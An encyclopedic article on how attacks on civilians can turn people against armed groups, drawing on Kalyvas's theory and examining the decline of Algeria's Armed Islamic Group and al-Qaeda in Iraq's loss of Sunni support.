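# Backlash against indiscriminate violence as a cause of militant decline

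## How attacks on civilians can turn people against an armed group

Backlash against indiscriminate violence occurs when an armed group turns people against it by harming civilians. People who used to hide, feed or fund the fighters stop doing so, or start helping the fighters' enemies. Researchers on civil war and terrorism count backlash among the causes of militant decline, and their usual example is the Armed Islamic Group of Algeria, which collapsed in the late 1990s amid massacres of villagers. Despite the example's popularity, it is hard to establish whether backlash brought down that group or any other. A theory of backlash also has to explain why some groups have killed civilians for years without suffering much as a result.

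### What fighters get from civilians

Guerrillas and terrorists are nearly always weaker than the state they fight, and they make up for it by hiding. The standard account of how this works comes from the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2006), in *A Theory of Irregular War I* and the chapters that follow it in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*. The state's soldiers outnumber and outgun the fighters but cannot tell them from civilians, which Kalyvas calls the "identification problem". In 1993 MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, revealed that it spent 44% of its budget on fighting the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which had around six hundred members under arms.

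An armed group needs civilians' cooperation to stay hidden. Civilians give it shelter, food and money. They also supply recruits, often several from the same family. In the IRA battalions of 1916–23 that one historian examined, brothers made up between 37% and 58% of the men. Civilians pass on information about where the army is going and who has been talking to it. They also lend the group legitimacy, because fighters who claim to act for a people need those people not to disown them. Above all, civilians keep quiet about the group. A former IRA man recalled that "the community fed us, hid us, opened their homes to us", and thought the organisation irrelevant without the community.

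A backlash can harm an armed group even if few people take an active part. Kalyvas cites a study of seven insurgencies between 1940 and 1962 in which the strong supporters of both sides together averaged 7% of the population. A group mainly needs everyone else to keep silent, and a handful of people can break that silence. The Vietcong, the communist guerrillas of South Vietnam, were content with one or two secret informants in a government-held hamlet. The French resistance lost more people to betrayal by its own members between 1942 and 1944 than to German action.

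Support in this sense means what people do, and their opinions are a poor guide to it. In December 1943, Vichy France's censors opened 4,352 letters from the Montpellier region that mentioned acts the regime classed as terrorism. Of these, 3,976 were hostile to the resistance and 142 were sympathetic, yet the resistance outlasted Vichy.

### Selective and indiscriminate violence

Selective violence targets particular people for what the attacker believes they have done, such as informing. Indiscriminate violence targets people for where they are or what group they belong to, regardless of what they have done individually. Kalyvas (2004) uses much the same definition in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* and argues that indiscriminate violence backfires under certain conditions, which are common.

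Whether violence is selective or indiscriminate depends on how the attacker picks the victims, not on how many die. By one estimate, the Vietcong selectively assassinated as many as 50,000 people in a decade and a half. In 1953, Mau Mau rebels killed seventy-four men in the Kenyan village of Lari. The attack became notorious as an indiscriminate massacre, but the historian David Anderson later found that the attackers had gone to the homes of chiefs, councillors and militia leaders and left the neighbours alone. Perception also matters, because villagers who believe a dead man was an informer will take his death as a warning not to inform, even if the killers chose him at random.

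Most of the indiscriminate killers in Kalyvas's examples are armies and occupiers, because they usually know less about a village than the guerrillas who live in it. The backlash therefore tends to help the guerrillas. German reprisals in occupied Greece burned men's homes and left them little choice but to join the partisans. For a militant group to decline in this way, the rebels have to do the killing and the state has to offer refuge. Kalyvas gives reasons to expect this, since rebels also kill indiscriminately where they lack information: in cities, in villages that have set up pro-government militias, and in places where they have lost their local organisation. Fear and revenge then drive people to join militias. But his book has much less evidence of rebels losing a war this way than of armies driving people to join the rebels.

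### Why innocence brings no safety

Collective punishment is meant to make innocent people save themselves by restraining or denouncing the guilty. In March 1944 the German command in Greece announced that it would answer each act of sabotage by hanging three residents of the nearest village, unless someone caught the saboteurs within forty-eight hours or the villagers could prove that they had tried to discourage them. This approach works only if the innocent know who the guilty are, have some hold over them, and can survive denouncing them. When the villagers of Malandreni, in southern Greece, asked the communist partisans in April 1944 to call off an ambush that was sure to bring reprisals, the regional party boss asked the man who brought the request whether he was representing the Germans.

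Kalyvas's main objection is that a threat deters people only if obedience makes them safer, and under indiscriminate violence it does not. In an invented example, a villager knows where a few rebels sleep and could tell the army. While the rebels kill selectively, the villager has a 1% risk of being killed if he stays quiet and a 20% risk if he informs. Few people would accept an extra 19 percentage points of risk for a reward or a grudge. If the rebels start killing whoever happens to be in the village, the risk becomes 10% either way. Informing then adds no risk, even though the rebels are killing many more innocent people.

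Since the risk is the same whether or not the villager informs, fear no longer discourages informing, but it gives no reason to inform either. Another motive, such as a reward or the murder of a cousin, can now decide the matter. The French political thinker Raymond Aron made this point about rebel recruitment, which he thought would rise "as risks of passivity and insurgency begin to equalise".

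Sometimes the innocent are worse off than members of the resistance. In occupied Poland, members of the underground carried better identity papers than other people, had answers ready for the police, and could count on the organisation to hide them or pay a bribe. Outsiders trusted their innocence to protect them and took fewer precautions. In northern Greece, the active communists had already fled when a disillusioned former communist heard that he was on a German arrest list. He refused to run because he was no longer involved in anything, and the Germans executed him.

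People also see punishing the innocent as deeply unfair, and outrage makes some of them willing to take risks they would reject if they weighed them calmly. But Kalyvas adds that anger produces armed resistance only where an organisation exists to use it. Armed leftists in Argentina tried to provoke the army into indiscriminate repression, hoping to start a revolution. The repression destroyed them and left the people it outraged with no organisation to join.

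If such violence is so self-defeating, why would anyone use it? Kalyvas's answer is mainly that it is cheap, at least at first: finding the one informer in a village takes informers of one's own. Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025), in *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*, turn the argument into a small game that gives a sharper answer. Let α, a number between 0 and 1, be the group's control over a territory. When a civilian helps the enemy, the group identifies the right person with probability α and otherwise suspects someone innocent. The civilian gains r by getting away with it and loses 1 by dying, so if the group is going to kill its suspect, helping the enemy pays as long as

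(1 − α)r ≥ α, which is the same as α ≤ r/(1 + r).

For the group, letting the helper get away costs s. Killing the wrong person costs s as well, because the real helper is still at large, plus a further c for the supporters whom the killing alienates. Killing the suspect is therefore worthwhile when

(1 − α)(s + c) < s, which is the same as α > c/(s + c).

With invented values of r = 1, s = 0.6 and c = 0.2, killings happen when control is between 25% and 50%. At 30% control, seven in ten victims are innocent, yet the group still does better by killing suspects than by letting them go. A group that loses less by alienating people has a smaller c and will kill on worse information, because it has less reason to be careful about whom it kills.

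### Why a protector matters

Suppose the army now gives the villager in the example somewhere to go, by arming a village militia and keeping a garrison nearby. Joining the militia carries a 4% risk of death, while staying quiet still carries 10%, so even a villager who cares only about survival will join. The same militia would not have attracted this villager while the rebels were killing selectively, because staying quiet then carried a risk of only 1%.

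But the army may hand out a few old rifles and leave. The rebels come back at night to punish the village, and militia members now run a 25% risk. Staying quiet is safer, at 10%, so only someone angry enough to accept an extra 15 percentage points of risk would join. Robert Thompson, a British writer on counterinsurgency, warned against enlisting villagers in places the army could not hold: "it is merely asking them to commit suicide." In Bangladesh in 1971, a volunteer guided a Pakistani army column to a rebel hideout and came home to find his three sons dead and his daughter kidnapped.

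A protector is a state, army or militia that can shield civilians who turn against an armed group. Kalyvas's best comparison comes from wartime Greece. In October 1941, after a new partisan band had killed some German soldiers, German troops burned two northern villages and shot all 207 of their male inhabitants. The surrounding villages formed militias against the partisans and handed a few of them over. Resistance in the area faded that winter. German reprisals in 1943–44 had no such effect, because by then the partisans were strong enough to shelter civilians and punish defectors. In Guatemala in the early 1980s, as in the first Greek case, the army's massacres pushed villagers away from the rebels, who could not protect them. By the same logic, militant groups' terror should backfire where the state can protect people and may well work where it cannot.

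The case for backlash is less settled than the number of examples suggests. Kalyvas presents the claim that indiscriminate violence is counterproductive as a conjecture, and concedes that nobody has controlled comparisons of wars with and without such violence. Some testimony contradicts it. A Vietcong organiser, for example, thought the movement was weaker in villages that the government shelled often. The theory also covers only attackers who want to control a population, because a group that wants to drive people out or exterminate them has no use for their obedience. *Killing Civilians in Civil War* (Brandsch 2020) proposes that the same violence can intimidate people and turn them against the attacker at once, and its introduction cites comparative and statistical findings on both sides. Kikuta and colleagues add that statistical estimates can be biased, because armed groups have some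 choice over where to settle for partial control. In their model, groups do so where killing civilians works well, so a simple regression will exaggerate the effect of partial control on violence.

### Two forms of backlash

Withdrawal of support means that people stop giving a group shelter, silence, money, recruits or approval, as when a family evades the rebels' tax. Counter-mobilisation means that people, rival groups or states organise, inform or fight against the group, as when a village forms a militia. Some acts fit both categories. An informer, for example, stops keeping silent about the group and gives its enemy a target.

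The distinction matters because withdrawal hurts a group only if it needs what people are withholding. Dependence here means how much an armed group needs the cooperation of the people it harms in order to survive and act. Fighters funded by diamonds or a foreign government can lose all their support in a district and keep operating. Counter-mobilisation can hurt even a group that doesn't depend on civilians, because a militia can kill fighters who need nothing from the village.

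Neither form of backlash begins unless people blame the armed group for the harm, and this attribution does not always match who carried out the violence. When French resistance fighters left the town of Saint-Amand to face German reprisals in June 1944, one resident complained that the fighters had ordered the drinks and left the town to pay. Sixty years later, a sheikh in Darfur blamed the rebels in similar terms for destruction that had followed their presence.

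### Backlash in Cronin's account of how campaigns end

Audrey Kurth Cronin (2009), in *How Terrorism Ends*, used a database of nearly 500 groups to identify six patterns in how terrorist campaigns end. Backlash belongs to the pattern she calls failure. It follows a "targeting error", an attack on a target that the group's own constituents regard as illegitimate, and leads them to abandon the group or even move towards the government. Cronin also counts selective attacks as targeting errors, such as the Red Brigades' murder of the Italian politician Aldo Moro. It is less clear how often such errors end a group. In Alterman, Abrahms and colleagues (2011), *Roundtable on Audrey Kurth Cronin. How Terrorism Ends*, the political scientist Max Abrahms reads the book as finding that backlash is arguably the most common way for groups to leave terrorism, which suits his own thesis that attacks on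 civilians are politically counterproductive. Cronin's own summary for CTC Sentinel, a counterterrorism journal, is more guarded. It describes targeting errors as a classic reason for losing popular support, but notes that endings overlap and most have several causes. START's *VEO 'targeting errors' can lead to erosion of popular support* (2012), a review by an American terrorism research centre, rates the hypothesis as well supported by both qualitative and quantitative work, though most of the cases it describes are Cronin's.

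### Questions to put to each case

To say that backlash brought a group down is to make several claims at once, and a case can fail on any of them.

1. Did opinion turn? Polls, marches and sermons are evidence, best of all when something comparable exists from before the violence.
2. Did it turn because of the violence? People also resent taxes and petty rules, and they drift towards whoever is winning. A communist commander in the Philippines put the rise of local vigilantes down partly to "too much taxing".
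3. Did behaviour change? Hostile letters did not finish the French resistance. Tips to the police, falling recruitment, unpaid levies and new militias show more than disapproval does.
4. Was there a protector? If there was none, quiet villagers may be terrified rather than loyal, and their passivity says little about how they judge the group.
5. Did the group decline for this reason or another? An arrest, an army offensive, a split or an amnesty in the same months could have done the work alone. Backlash may also have mattered through one of them, as when an informer's tip leads to the arrest.

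## Algeria: the collapse of the Armed Islamic Group

In the mid-1990s the Armed Islamic Group (GIA, from its French initials) had thousands of fighters and was the most dangerous rebel force in Algeria. By the end of 2004 it had about thirty. In between, it became notorious for massacring villagers, and several of its allies said they broke with it because of the killing. The GIA is therefore the usual example of a militant group destroyed by backlash. But the state also grew much stronger in those years, and there is still no agreement on who carried out the massacres or why.

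### A cancelled election

In December 1991 the Islamic Salvation Front (FIS), an Islamist party, won 47% of the vote in the first round of a parliamentary election, twice the ruling party's share. The army stopped the election in January 1992, forced out the president and soon banned the FIS. The authorities then detained 30,000 to 40,000 supporters and suspected sympathisers, mostly in desert camps, according to Ashour (2008) in *Islamist De-Radicalization in Algeria*.

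The GIA attracted people who took this as proof that elections were useless. Mapping Militants, an online collection of profiles of armed groups, dates its founding to October 1992, when Algerian veterans of the war in Afghanistan joined radicals at home. The GIA never fought for the FIS. It rejected elections on principle, and its slogan was "no truce, no dialogue, no reconciliation". From 1993 it was killing journalists and intellectuals, so its violence against civilians began well before the village massacres.

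On 13 May 1994 the main armed groups united under the GIA's name and declared it the only legitimate jihadi organisation in the country. Two former provisional leaders of the FIS, Muhammad Said and Abd al-Razzaq Rajjam, also joined. Ashour thinks they had practical reasons, since the GIA had experienced soldiers and controlled some areas in central Algeria. The Islamic Salvation Army (AIS), which was loyal to the FIS, stayed out. Its commander, Madani Mezraq, later recalled how hard it was to tell his men that he opposed the merger "when the GIA was at the peak of its strength".

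### The purges

Djamel Zitouni became the GIA's emir, or commander, in September 1994. He extended the group's attacks to France, where its bombs killed ten people in 1995. He also turned against the politicians who had just joined him. In 1995 the GIA expelled the FIS's two main leaders from its consultative council and killed Said and Rajjam on Zitouni's orders.

These killings were selective, but the GIA still lost fighters and territory because of them. Skirmishes between the GIA and the AIS in 1995 grew into a war. Ali Ben Hajar, who had won a seat for the FIS in the cancelled election, broke away from the GIA and led a militia of 300 to 500 men. In July 1996 this militia ambushed and killed Zitouni. Ashour reports that the AIS gained ground from the GIA in 1996 and 1997, mainly because the GIA's conduct had alienated allied militias and possible sympathisers. The AIS had to fight for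 this ground in only a few places.

The GIA was therefore losing allies before the largest massacres began, partly because it murdered Islamist leaders. This fits Cronin's idea of a targeting error, which covers selective attacks, better than it fits a backlash against indiscriminate violence.

Support from abroad weakened at about the same time. Schanzer (2002), in *Algeria's GSPC and America's 'War on Terror'*, writes that al-Qaeda had helped the Afghan veterans who founded the GIA, but the GIA's indiscriminate tactics in 1996 and 1997 alienated both al-Qaeda and most Algerians.

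### The massacres

Antar Zouabri, who led the GIA after Zitouni's death, extended its list of enemies to the whole population. In a sixty-page manifesto of 1996, *The Sharp Sword*, he argued that killing civilians was justified because Algerians had failed in their religious duty to fight the government. In late 1996, attackers began to wipe out whole families and hamlets. Most of the early massacres took place in the farming country south of Algiers. At the end of 1997, the largest ones shifted to the remote mountains of Relizane province, in the west.

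The fullest account of what the press reported at the time is a doctoral thesis, Mundy (2010), *Representation, civil war and humanitarian intervention*. On the night of 28 August 1997, attackers entered the village of Raïs, less than thirty kilometres from Algiers, and spent several hours shooting people, cutting their throats and burning them in their homes. Less than a month later, attackers did the same at Bentalha, on the edge of the capital. The death tolls vary widely:

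| Place | Date | Official toll | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raïs | 28–29 August 1997 | 98 | 200 to 375 |
| Bentalha | 22–23 September 1997 | 85 | at least 200; 417 according to Ashour |
| Villages in Relizane | 30–31 December 1997 | 78 | up to 412 |
| Had Chekala area, Relizane | 3–4 January 1998 | none given | 150 to 500 |
| Sidi Hamed | 11–12 January 1998 | 103 | 256 to 400 |

The government had reason to understate death tolls, and hospital staff and survivors usually gave higher figures. In Relizane, journalists struggled to reach villages that had no telephone lines and were hours from a main road. In 2006 a senior official said that one of the Relizane massacres had killed a thousand people.

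Totals for the whole period are just as uncertain. Kalyvas counted 86 massacres with at least four deaths each between late 1996 and the end of 1998, with a total of between 3,147 and 3,865 people killed. Algeria Watch, a dissident group in exile, used the same threshold and roughly the same period and counted 182 massacres and 5,183 deaths. By any of these counts, the massacres caused a small share of the deaths in the war, which killed somewhere between 50,000 and 200,000 people.

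In September 1997 the GIA appeared to claim responsibility for the massacres, burnings and kidnappings. Its Communiqué 51, which carried Zouabri's signature, called them "an offering to God" and promised more, on the grounds that anyone who supported the government was an infidel.

### Allies and fighters leave

The communiqué, which justified the massacres, appeared in *Al-Ansar*, the GIA's newsletter in London. Its publisher, the preacher Abu Hamza al-Masri, had supported the group through years of killing, but he hesitated before printing the communiqué. A few days later he cut his ties with the GIA, calling its thinking and its actions "all shameful". This is very clear evidence of a supporter withdrawing over the massacres, because he left soon after reading the justification and gave it as his reason.

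It is harder to say how much money and how many recruits the GIA lost abroad. Schanzer quotes an American government report for 2001, which found that a rival group had largely taken over the GIA's foreign networks, including their finances, weapons and false documents. But Mapping Militants reports that the GIA allegedly stayed on good terms with Algerians in France, who had long been among its main sources of money and lived far from the villages where the killing took place.

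On 21 September 1997, the day before the attack on Bentalha, the AIS announced a ceasefire that would take effect on 1 October. Mezraq later explained that jihad in Algeria had come close to being "buried by its own sons", because the massacres and the fighting among Islamists had ruined its reputation and lost it popular support. Another AIS commander, Mustafa Kabir, complained that the killers were using the AIS "as an umbrella", since few people outside the movement could tell one armed Islamist group from another. The AIS had also failed to protect its own people. In 1997 the GIA said it had killed 31 "convicted apostates" in a village in Médéa province. They were mostly women and children from Ben Hajar's extended family.

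The AIS had other reasons to stop fighting besides the massacres. By 1997 it was fighting the army, the pro-government militias and the GIA at once, and FIS politicians had failed three times to negotiate a settlement. Its commanders opened their own channel through army officers in the east, some of them relatives. These contacts led to a meeting with the deputy head of military intelligence, apparently in the summer of 1997, before the Raïs massacre. The largest massacres may have hastened the truce, but they came too late to have started the talks.

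The truce also hurt the GIA, because it left the army with one fewer opponent and showed GIA fighters who wanted to give up a way to do so. No fighters left the GIA when the AIS stopped fighting, since the two groups had already been enemies for two years, but Ashour reports that some GIA factions joined the AIS in disarming.

The most damaging split came in 1998, when Hassan Hattab, a GIA commander, left to form the Salafist Group for Preaching and Combat (GSPC) and condemned "shedding the blood of innocent people in massacres". He was allegedly worried that the GIA's methods were driving away the supporters it had won at the start of the war. According to Schanzer, the GSPC began with 700 fighters and had an estimated 4,000 by 2002. It promised to attack the state rather than civilians, but did not always keep this promise. Other factions left the GIA both over its violence and because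 they believed its leaders were working with the security services.

In 1999 the government offered an amnesty to fighters who gave up their weapons. The AIS, which had between 5,000 and 7,000 men, dissolved itself in January 2000, and many GIA members also surrendered. The amnesty makes these defections hard to interpret, because a man who went home in 1999 may have been sickened by the massacres or just tired and glad of the chance to leave.

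### Villagers take up arms

The growth of village militias may be the best evidence of counter-mobilisation in Algeria. By the end of the 1990s, pro-government militias had an estimated 200,000 to 500,000 men, which would have made them the largest armed force in the country. After a massacre in the Algiers suburb of Béni Messous in September 1997, the Associated Press reported that residents were putting up barricades and arming themselves.

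Many villagers wanted weapons before anyone attacked them. Survivors at Sidi Hamed told the British ambassador that they had been asking the authorities for guns for three months and had a list of 200 names. The authorities withheld the weapons. The people of Raïs had formed no militia because they trusted the nearby barracks to protect them, but the soldiers did not come in time. People who heard about Raïs could conclude that neutrality was no longer safe, that the army would not save them, and that they had to arm themselves.

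The size of the militias is a poor measure of how many Algerians had turned against the GIA because of what it did. Some men probably joined for the pay. *Explaining the Violence Pattern of the Algerian Civil War* (Hagelstein, 2008) suggests that the government used the militias partly as welfare for the unemployed young men whom the rebels might otherwise have recruited. Militiamen also had feuds of their own. In April 1998 the authorities arrested two mayors in Relizane, both of whom ran militias, over the killing of dozens of civilians, but released them within days and never tried them.

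The evidence about everyone else is even thinner, as there seem to be no polls showing opinion of the GIA before and after 1997. Most Algerians had stayed out of the conflict from the beginning, and the rebels never won the active support of the millions who had voted for the FIS. So the GIA may have had less popular support to lose than its size in 1994 suggests.

### The end of the group

Soldiers or police killed Zouabri in February 2002 in a house in Boufarik, a town south of Algiers. The Jamestown Foundation's *Algerian GIA Group Decapitated* repeats a rumour that Hattab told the security forces where to find him. In July 2004 Nourredine Boudiafi murdered Zouabri's successor, Rachid Oukali, and took his place. The police caught Boudiafi that November, and on 1 December they killed the next emir on his way to his investiture.

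The authorities then estimated that the GIA had about thirty men left, in two bands. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, the group had never recovered from its splits of 1996 to 1998, and its leaders usually took power by having their predecessors killed. By this stage the group had been small and isolated for years, and arrests were eliminating what was left of it.

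### Atiyah's verdict

Atiyah, an al-Qaeda commander who had lived through these events, blamed the rebels. In 2006 American forces in Iraq captured a letter he had written to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the head of al-Qaeda there, and the Combating Terrorism Center at the American military academy published a translation with *Letter Exposes New Leader in Al-Qa`ida High Command* (2006). Atiyah wrote that in 1994 and 1995 he had seen the Algerian movement on the verge of taking power, but that it then destroyed itself by ignoring people and alienating them through "oppression, deviance, and severity". He concluded that "their enemy did not defeat them, but rather they defeated themselves".

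Atiyah's testimony deserves some weight, because a jihadist would have found it easier to blame the army or its spies. But he was writing to persuade a brutal commander to treat people better, and Algeria was a useful warning. He also seems to have exaggerated how close the rebels came to winning. Hugh Roberts, a specialist on Algeria whom Mundy cites, thinks the outskirts of Algiers were the only sizeable area they ever controlled. In this passage, Atiyah complains of harshness in general and does not mention the village massacres, so he could just as well mean the purges and the petty tyranny of GIA rule.

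### Did decline cause the massacres?

*Wanton and Senseless?* (Kalyvas 1999) argues that the GIA's massacres were a rational strategy and that most of them were selective. The rebels' hold on these areas had become unstable, civilians were defecting to the government in large numbers, and violence on all sides was escalating. The rebels used terror to punish villagers who had changed sides and to deter others from following them. This is the paper's main challenge to the usual backlash explanation, because if the GIA killed villagers when it was already losing their support, and for that reason, the fact that massacres and decline came together proves little about backlash.

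Several pieces of evidence fit this argument. The GIA had been losing ground since 1996, and the government was arming villages before the worst massacres. An Algerian newspaper reported that the people of Bentalha had driven out the family of the local GIA commander shortly before he organised the attack. A woman the authorities presented to the press as a captured participant said her job at Bentalha had been to point out who should die. Both stories reached the press through the state or under its censorship, so they are weak evidence, but they match the kind of massacre Kalyvas describes.

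Even if Kalyvas is right, backlash may still have played a part. The GIA's earlier violence could have made the villagers defect. The massacres could then have driven away more people, giving the GIA more defectors to punish and leading to further killings. But the villagers may instead have defected because the army had come back and was handing out guns. In that case, the state's recovery set off both the defections and the massacres, and backlash contributed only later, if at all.

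The argument also affects how to classify the massacres. Attackers who killed infants cannot have believed that each victim had betrayed them. They may have chosen particular villages or families for disloyalty and then killed everyone there, in which case they selected their targets but killed indiscriminately within them. Whether loyalty to the GIA would have kept a family safe mattered a great deal to villagers deciding what to do, but no one has shown that it would have.

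Hagelstein tried to test a later version of Kalyvas's theory with data on about 5,500 violent events between 1992 and 2005. He divided northern Algeria into squares of about eleven kilometres a side and estimated how strong the government and the rebels were in each square each year. Violence was most common where the two were evenly matched, whereas Kalyvas expects more violence where one side has a slight advantage. Hagelstein's measure of slight advantage had no significant effect. The test is rough because he estimated strength from factors such as altitude, distance from the capital and the vote in 1991, a procedure he calls "highly arbitrary". He also pooled battles, bombings and massacres by every group.

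### Mundy's objections

Mundy (2013), in *"Wanton and Senseless" Revisited*, argues that studies of this kind impose a theory on a record too ambiguous to support it. Mundy's 2010 thesis, which contains an earlier version of the argument, describes the record's flaws. Kalyvas relied heavily on newspapers. By 1998 seventy Algerian journalists had been murdered, and from 1996 to 1998 censors at the printing works read every paper before it went to press. Reporters could write about massacres that the authorities blamed on Islamists, but could not investigate those massacres independently. The journalist listed most often in Kalyvas's bibliography also wrote for an Algerian daily fiercely hostile to the Islamists. Kalyvas admits that foreign journalists' accounts were fragmentary, but thinks his theory can help make sense of them.

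Mundy also objects to looking for a single explanation of the massacres. Once people had called an event a massacre, they assumed that the same group had carried it out, for the same purpose, as all the others. Yet some killings may have been militia reprisals, local feuds or attempts to clear valuable farmland. In April 1997, for example, attackers killed more than forty people at El Omaria, one day after a massacre at nearby Bougara. One French newspaper reported that militiamen and members of the security forces had carried out the killings in revenge, while the Associated Press cited witnesses who blamed Islamists.

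Mundy offers no rival theory and is equally critical of writers who blame the state for everything. These doubts are as much a problem for the backlash explanation as for Kalyvas, because both assume that the GIA did most of the killing. They do less damage to the evidence about allies and backers. Abu Hamza, Hattab and the AIS commanders gave their reasons in public, and historians can establish what they said without knowing who attacked Bentalha.

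### Infiltration

People began to suspect the state because the army failed to stop the killing. At Bentalha, soldiers were stationed at the edge of the town. According to the survivor's account that Ashour draws on, they blocked the roads during the six-hour massacre, while police floodlights lit the neighbourhood and a helicopter circled overhead. Officials said that the attackers had laid mines and that using heavy weapons would have killed more civilians.

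Deserters from the police and the intelligence service went further. In November 1997 a serving intelligence officer, whom *Le Monde* called "Hakim", said that the security services had heavily infiltrated the GIA. He claimed that the services themselves had carried out the Béni Messous massacre, and that infiltrated GIA units that had got out of control had committed the massacres at Raïs and Bentalha. Even the authenticity of Communiqué 51 is in doubt. The French interior ministry thought it looked authentic, but *Paris Match* reported that British intelligence had traced calls supposedly from the GIA to an Algerian army facility.

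Mapping Militants notes that nobody has independently confirmed the infiltration claims, and neither the Algerian government nor any foreign body has held a formal inquiry into the massacres. Most of the witnesses were anonymous, and several were seeking asylum in Britain. The services quite plausibly had agents in the GIA, since intelligence services generally try to infiltrate such groups, but the evidence does not settle whether those agents ordered massacres.

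For the theory of backlash, whom the public blamed for the massacres matters more than who ordered them. If state agents did push the GIA into killing villagers to discredit it, and the public blamed the GIA, then the plan worked through backlash, and the case would show how much an enemy can gain by provoking one. The AIS truce shows how this could happen, because AIS commanders said the massacres were ruining the Islamists' reputation whoever was behind them. But Algerians who blamed the government had no reason to turn against the GIA over the massacres, and nobody knows how many of them there were.

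### The recovery of the state

The Algerian state was nearly bankrupt when the war began, and oil and gas income rescued it. Hagelstein's figures show that government revenue almost tripled between 1993 and 1997 and reached nearly five times its 1993 level by 2000. He mentions no adjustment for inflation, so the real increase was probably smaller. The government spent the money first on the army and the militias and later on public works. Unemployment fell from 30% to 15% in the four years after 2001, which left fewer young men with nothing to lose by joining the rebels.

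The army also killed many fighters. The prime minister said in 2006 that the security forces had killed 17,000 of the 25,000 armed Islamists who were active between 1992 and 1997. If that is right, these deaths could explain most of the rebels' decline even without a public backlash. But official figures for dead rebels are not reliable. The interior ministry gave a total of 20,000 at the end of 1994, while the government's human rights monitor later counted only 5,029 for 1994 and 1995 combined.

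One would like to see whether the rebels weakened suddenly after the massacres. The closest thing to a measure is Hagelstein's index of rebel strength, which depends on the share of battles that the rebels started:

rebel strength in a given year = 2 × (share of battles started by rebels that year ÷ share in 1993)

The rebels started 13% of battles in 1993, so the index for that year is 2. It was 1.86 in 1997, rose to 3.18 in 2001 and fell to 1.93 in 2005, which shows no lasting fall after the massacres. However, a group can start the same share of far fewer battles, and the index does not separate the GIA from the GSPC. Hagelstein also suspects that the army concealed some of its defeats.

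The GSPC faced the same army and militias as the GIA and refused the same amnesty, yet by Schanzer's figures it grew almost sixfold between 1998 and 2002 while the GIA shrank. Oil money cannot explain that difference. The GSPC's promise to spare civilians is a likely reason, although the group also gained by taking in men who were fleeing the GIA's internal killings. Restraint did not bring victory, however. The AIS, which stayed out of the massacres, gave up in 2000 without getting the FIS legalised again, and by the beginning of 2005 only an estimated 300 to 500 Islamist fighters remained in Algeria. Backlash helps explain why the GIA lost out to other rebels, but the recovery of the state better explains why the government defeated them all.

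## Iraq: al-Qaeda and the tribal revolt in Anbar

Atiyah wrote about Algeria because he feared that Abu Musab al-Zarqawi was making the same mistakes in Iraq. Zarqawi led al-Qaeda in Iraq (AQI), which claimed to defend the country's Sunni Arabs against the American occupiers and the Shiite majority. In September 2006, three months after an American air strike killed him, Sunni tribesmen in the western province of Anbar joined the Americans against AQI. By the end of 2007 their movement had spread across central Iraq, and AQI had retreated to a few districts in the north-west. Anbar is a better test of backlash than Algeria because Sunni tribes had already tried to break with AQI four times. They had much the same grievances each time, but only the last revolt had effective protection.

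### What turned Sunnis against the group

AQI murdered Sunni leaders who obstructed it. The Combating Terrorism Center has published captured letters that describe how Zarqawi's network assassinated tribal sheikhs and popular clerics. These killings were selective, but they angered people who were well placed to fight back. Kalyvas thinks anger leads to armed resistance only where an organisation can make use of it, and Anbar's tribes had their own leaders and armed men.

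AQI also competed with local people for money. *Testing the Surge* (Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, 2012), a study of why violence fell in Iraq in 2007, describes a set of insurgents from the 1920s Brigade, a prominent Sunni guerrilla faction. They had been on AQI's side but turned against it in late 2005 because of its criminal activities and because it had taken over their income from smuggling.

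Atiyah's letter to Zarqawi also suggests everyday coercion. Atiyah complained that jihadist fighters were arrogant and too harsh with people who disagreed with them, and he told Zarqawi to tolerate people's faults and not rush to reform them. But he was writing from Pakistan, so his letter is only indirect evidence of how AQI treated people in Anbar.

AQI's mass bombings also harmed its own Sunni constituents, often by provoking Shiite reprisals. After the group bombed the Golden Dome, a Shiite shrine in Samarra, in February 2006, Shiite militias began driving Sunnis out of mixed districts of Baghdad, and AQI could not protect them.

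It is therefore hard to say how much of the revolt was a reaction to indiscriminate violence. The tribes' best-documented complaints are about murdered leaders and lost income, and the clearest reaction to a mass killing took place outside Iraq.

### The Amman hotel bombings

On 9 November 2005, suicide bombers attacked three hotels in Amman, Jordan, killing about 60 people, including members of a wedding party. Real Instituto Elcano's *Jordan* notes that AQI claimed responsibility. Zarqawi was Jordanian, and many Jordanians had admired al-Qaeda.

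In May 2005, before the bombings, 57% of Jordanians thought that suicide bombing and other violence against civilians was often or sometimes justified in defence of Islam. Pew Research Center's *The Great Divide* (2006) found that this had fallen to 29% by the following spring, while confidence in Osama bin Laden had fallen from 60% to 24%. Natasha Tynes' *A majority of Jordanians now view al-Qaeda as terrorist group* (2006) quotes a newspaper report on University of Jordan polls, in which the share of Jordanians who called bin Laden's organisation a legitimate resistance group fell from 66.8% in 2004 to 20% in December 2005.

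Support for such violence was also falling elsewhere, so the bombings may not explain the whole drop. WorldPublicOpinion's *Large and Growing Numbers of Muslims Reject Terrorism, Bin Laden* (2006) gives Pew results in which the share who thought attacks on civilians often or sometimes justified fell over the same year by 11 percentage points in Pakistan and 5 in Indonesia, compared with 28 in Jordan. Indonesia had also suffered an attack that autumn, on restaurants in Bali, but only 15% of Indonesian Muslims had approved of such violence to begin with. Most of the drop in Jordan must have had a local cause, and the hotel bombings are the obvious one.

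In the days after the attack, some Jordanians blamed the CIA or Israel's Mossad. According to analysts quoted in Ammon News' *Attacks changed view of terrorism* (2009), these theories lost their appeal after the police caught Sajida Rishawi, a would-be bomber who had survived.

Jordanian Muslims' confidence in bin Laden was still low more than three years after it dropped, at 28% in 2009 (Horowitz 2009), but opinion of AQI itself recovered somewhat. In 2006, 72% of Jordanians called it a terrorist organisation. Within about three years that share had halved, and many people now said they did not know. Fares Braizat, who ran the polls, thought these people called AQI terrorist if it had just killed a large number of civilians, but were more likely to call it resistance if it had just attacked the American-led coalition.

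Jordanians did not turn towards AQI's enemies. The share with an unfavourable view of the United States rose from 80% to 85% in the year of the bombings. AQI could also survive a collapse in its popularity in Amman because it did not depend on Jordanians for shelter in Anbar.

### The warnings to Zarqawi

Al-Qaeda's leaders had begun to worry before the hotel bombings. Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Zarqawi on 9 July 2005. American forces obtained the letter in Iraq, apparently before it reached Zarqawi, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published it that October. In the announcement of its release, *Letter from al-Zawahiri to al-Zarqawi* (2005), ODNI said it had the "highest confidence" that the letter was genuine.

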